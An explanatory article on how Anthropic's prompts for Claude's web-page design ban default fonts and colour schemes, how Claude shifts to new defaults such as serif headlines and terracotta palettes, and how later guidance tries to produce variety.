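Anthropic's evidence consists of three pairs of example pages, with one page in each pair made using its longer prompt and the other made without it. The differences are obvious, but the examples don't measure how often Claude picks a particular font. A controlled count would be easy because a page's code names its fonts. A developer could send the same briefs many times, with and without the ban, and have a program tally the results. The results would matter to many people because Anthropic's *Frontend Design*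 plugin, which gives Claude this kind of guidance, has more than 1.1 million installs. If Claude replaces a banned default with a new one, the new default could appear on the pages of everyone who uses the plugin.

### What later versions ban

Anthropic kept revising the guidance as new defaults appeared.

| Instruction | Fonts banned | Defaults described |
|---|---|---|
| Typography prompt, November 2025 | Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato, system fonts | None |
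| Longer prompt, November 2025 | Inter, Roboto, Arial, system fonts | Purple gradients, Space Grotesk |
| Claude Design, April 2026 | Inter, Roboto, Arial, Fraunces, system fonts | Gradient backgrounds, rounded boxes with a coloured left border |
| Guide to Claude Opus 4.8 | Inter, Roboto, Arial, system fonts | Cream backgrounds, serif fonts, terracotta |
| Latest *Frontend Design* | None | Five complete looks |

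Claude Design is a product that builds web pages and other designs. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas describes reading its system prompt in the traffic between his browser and Anthropic. The prompt added Fraunces, a serif, to the banned fonts. When Valiukas asked for a surf retreat website without specifying fonts or colours, Claude avoided the banned fonts but used Instrument Serif, another serif, for the headlines and included terracotta in the palette.

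One page is weak evidence, but it fits what Anthropic later wrote about its next model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a persistent house style of cream backgrounds, terracotta accents and serif fonts such as Georgia, Fraunces and Playfair. Anthropic's typography prompt had recommended Playfair Display, among other fonts, in November 2025. The guide warns that instructions like "don't use cream" tend to move the model to another fixed palette instead of producing variety.

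Opus 4.8 produces the cream look when nobody has banned anything, so the look isn't a replacement default in the sense used so far. Instead, the default itself changed between models. Anthropic doesn't explain how, but the change suggests that new training, like a ban, can replace one default with another.

### Avoiding pages the model cannot see

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Frontend Design* turned the warning about Space Grotesk into an order: "NEVER converge on common choices (Space Grotesk, for example) across generations." Justin Wetch, who wrote a revision of the instruction, objected that a model can't obey this because it sees only the page it is making now.

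He is right about the comparison. Separate calls share no memory, so Claude has no record of how often it has already used Space Grotesk.

A model doesn't need to see its other answers to vary them, though, just as a die doesn't need to remember earlier rolls. If the instruction made Claude's probabilities for fonts more even, its pages would differ from call to call. But such instructions seldom do this, as Hou and Tang found when they asked for random solutions. Claude can easily follow only the part of the instruction that names a font in brackets. That name works as one more ban, and Claude can then default to the next most likely font.

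The line and the list of banned fonts were both gone from a 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Frontend Design*. The rewrite instructs Claude to plan the design first, then work through a similar prompt and see whether it arrives at a similar plan. If part of the original plan is similar, Claude should revise that part. This gives Claude a second design in its context to compare with the first. The rewrite also suggests that Claude keep notes on what it has tried, which it can use in later work if they are still available. Both changes answer Wetch's objection, though a model that has just written one plan may not come up with a very typical alternative.

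### Giving the model something to work from

The rewrite also instructs Claude to settle on one concrete subject, its audience and the page's purpose, and to draw its design choices from the subject's own materials, instruments and vocabulary. The latest version, on Tessl's *Frontend Design* page, contrasts a toy for girls aged 8 to 11 with a dashboard for financial analysts.

This can produce variety without any randomness in the model, for the same reason that shuffling the values in a puzzle did. Each client puts different words into the context, and those words change the logits, whereas a ban adds the same text for every client.

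The rewrite still describes looks to avoid, but as three whole styles: cream with a serif and terracotta, near-black with one bright accent, and a newspaper layout with thin rules. The latest version adds identical rounded cards and a set of stock details such as small labels in capitals, and notes that the terracotta is often close to Anthropic's own brand colour. The client's brief always takes priority, so Claude should use one of these looks if the brief asks for it. Where the brief leaves a choice open, Claude should avoid them, which is still a ban and could have the usual result of one. The growth from three looks to five suggests that Anthropic is still finding new defaults to ban.

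Anthropic recommends two other methods for Opus 4.8 and calls both reliable. One is to specify an alternative design. Its sample brief, for a supplement brand, lists five shades from silver-grey to near-black, square lettering with wide spacing, and corners with a radius of 4 pixels. This gets rid of the cream, but the variety comes from whoever writes the brief, and using the same brief for every client would replace one default style with another.

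The other method is to have Claude propose four visual directions, each with its colours and typeface, and let the user pick one before it builds anything. Claude writes all four in the same reply, so it can make each differ from those before it, as in a plain list of jokes. Anthropic says this also gives different directions from one run to the next, and recommends it to developers who used to rely on temperature for variety. Anthropic publishes no counts for either method.

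Anthropic also hasn't published a count for designs drawn from the subject. Tessl gives the latest version an average score of 97% over three test scenarios, which are too few to show whether pages for different clients look alike. Even when the approach works as intended, two surf schools with similar briefs give Claude nearly the same context and may well get nearly the same page.
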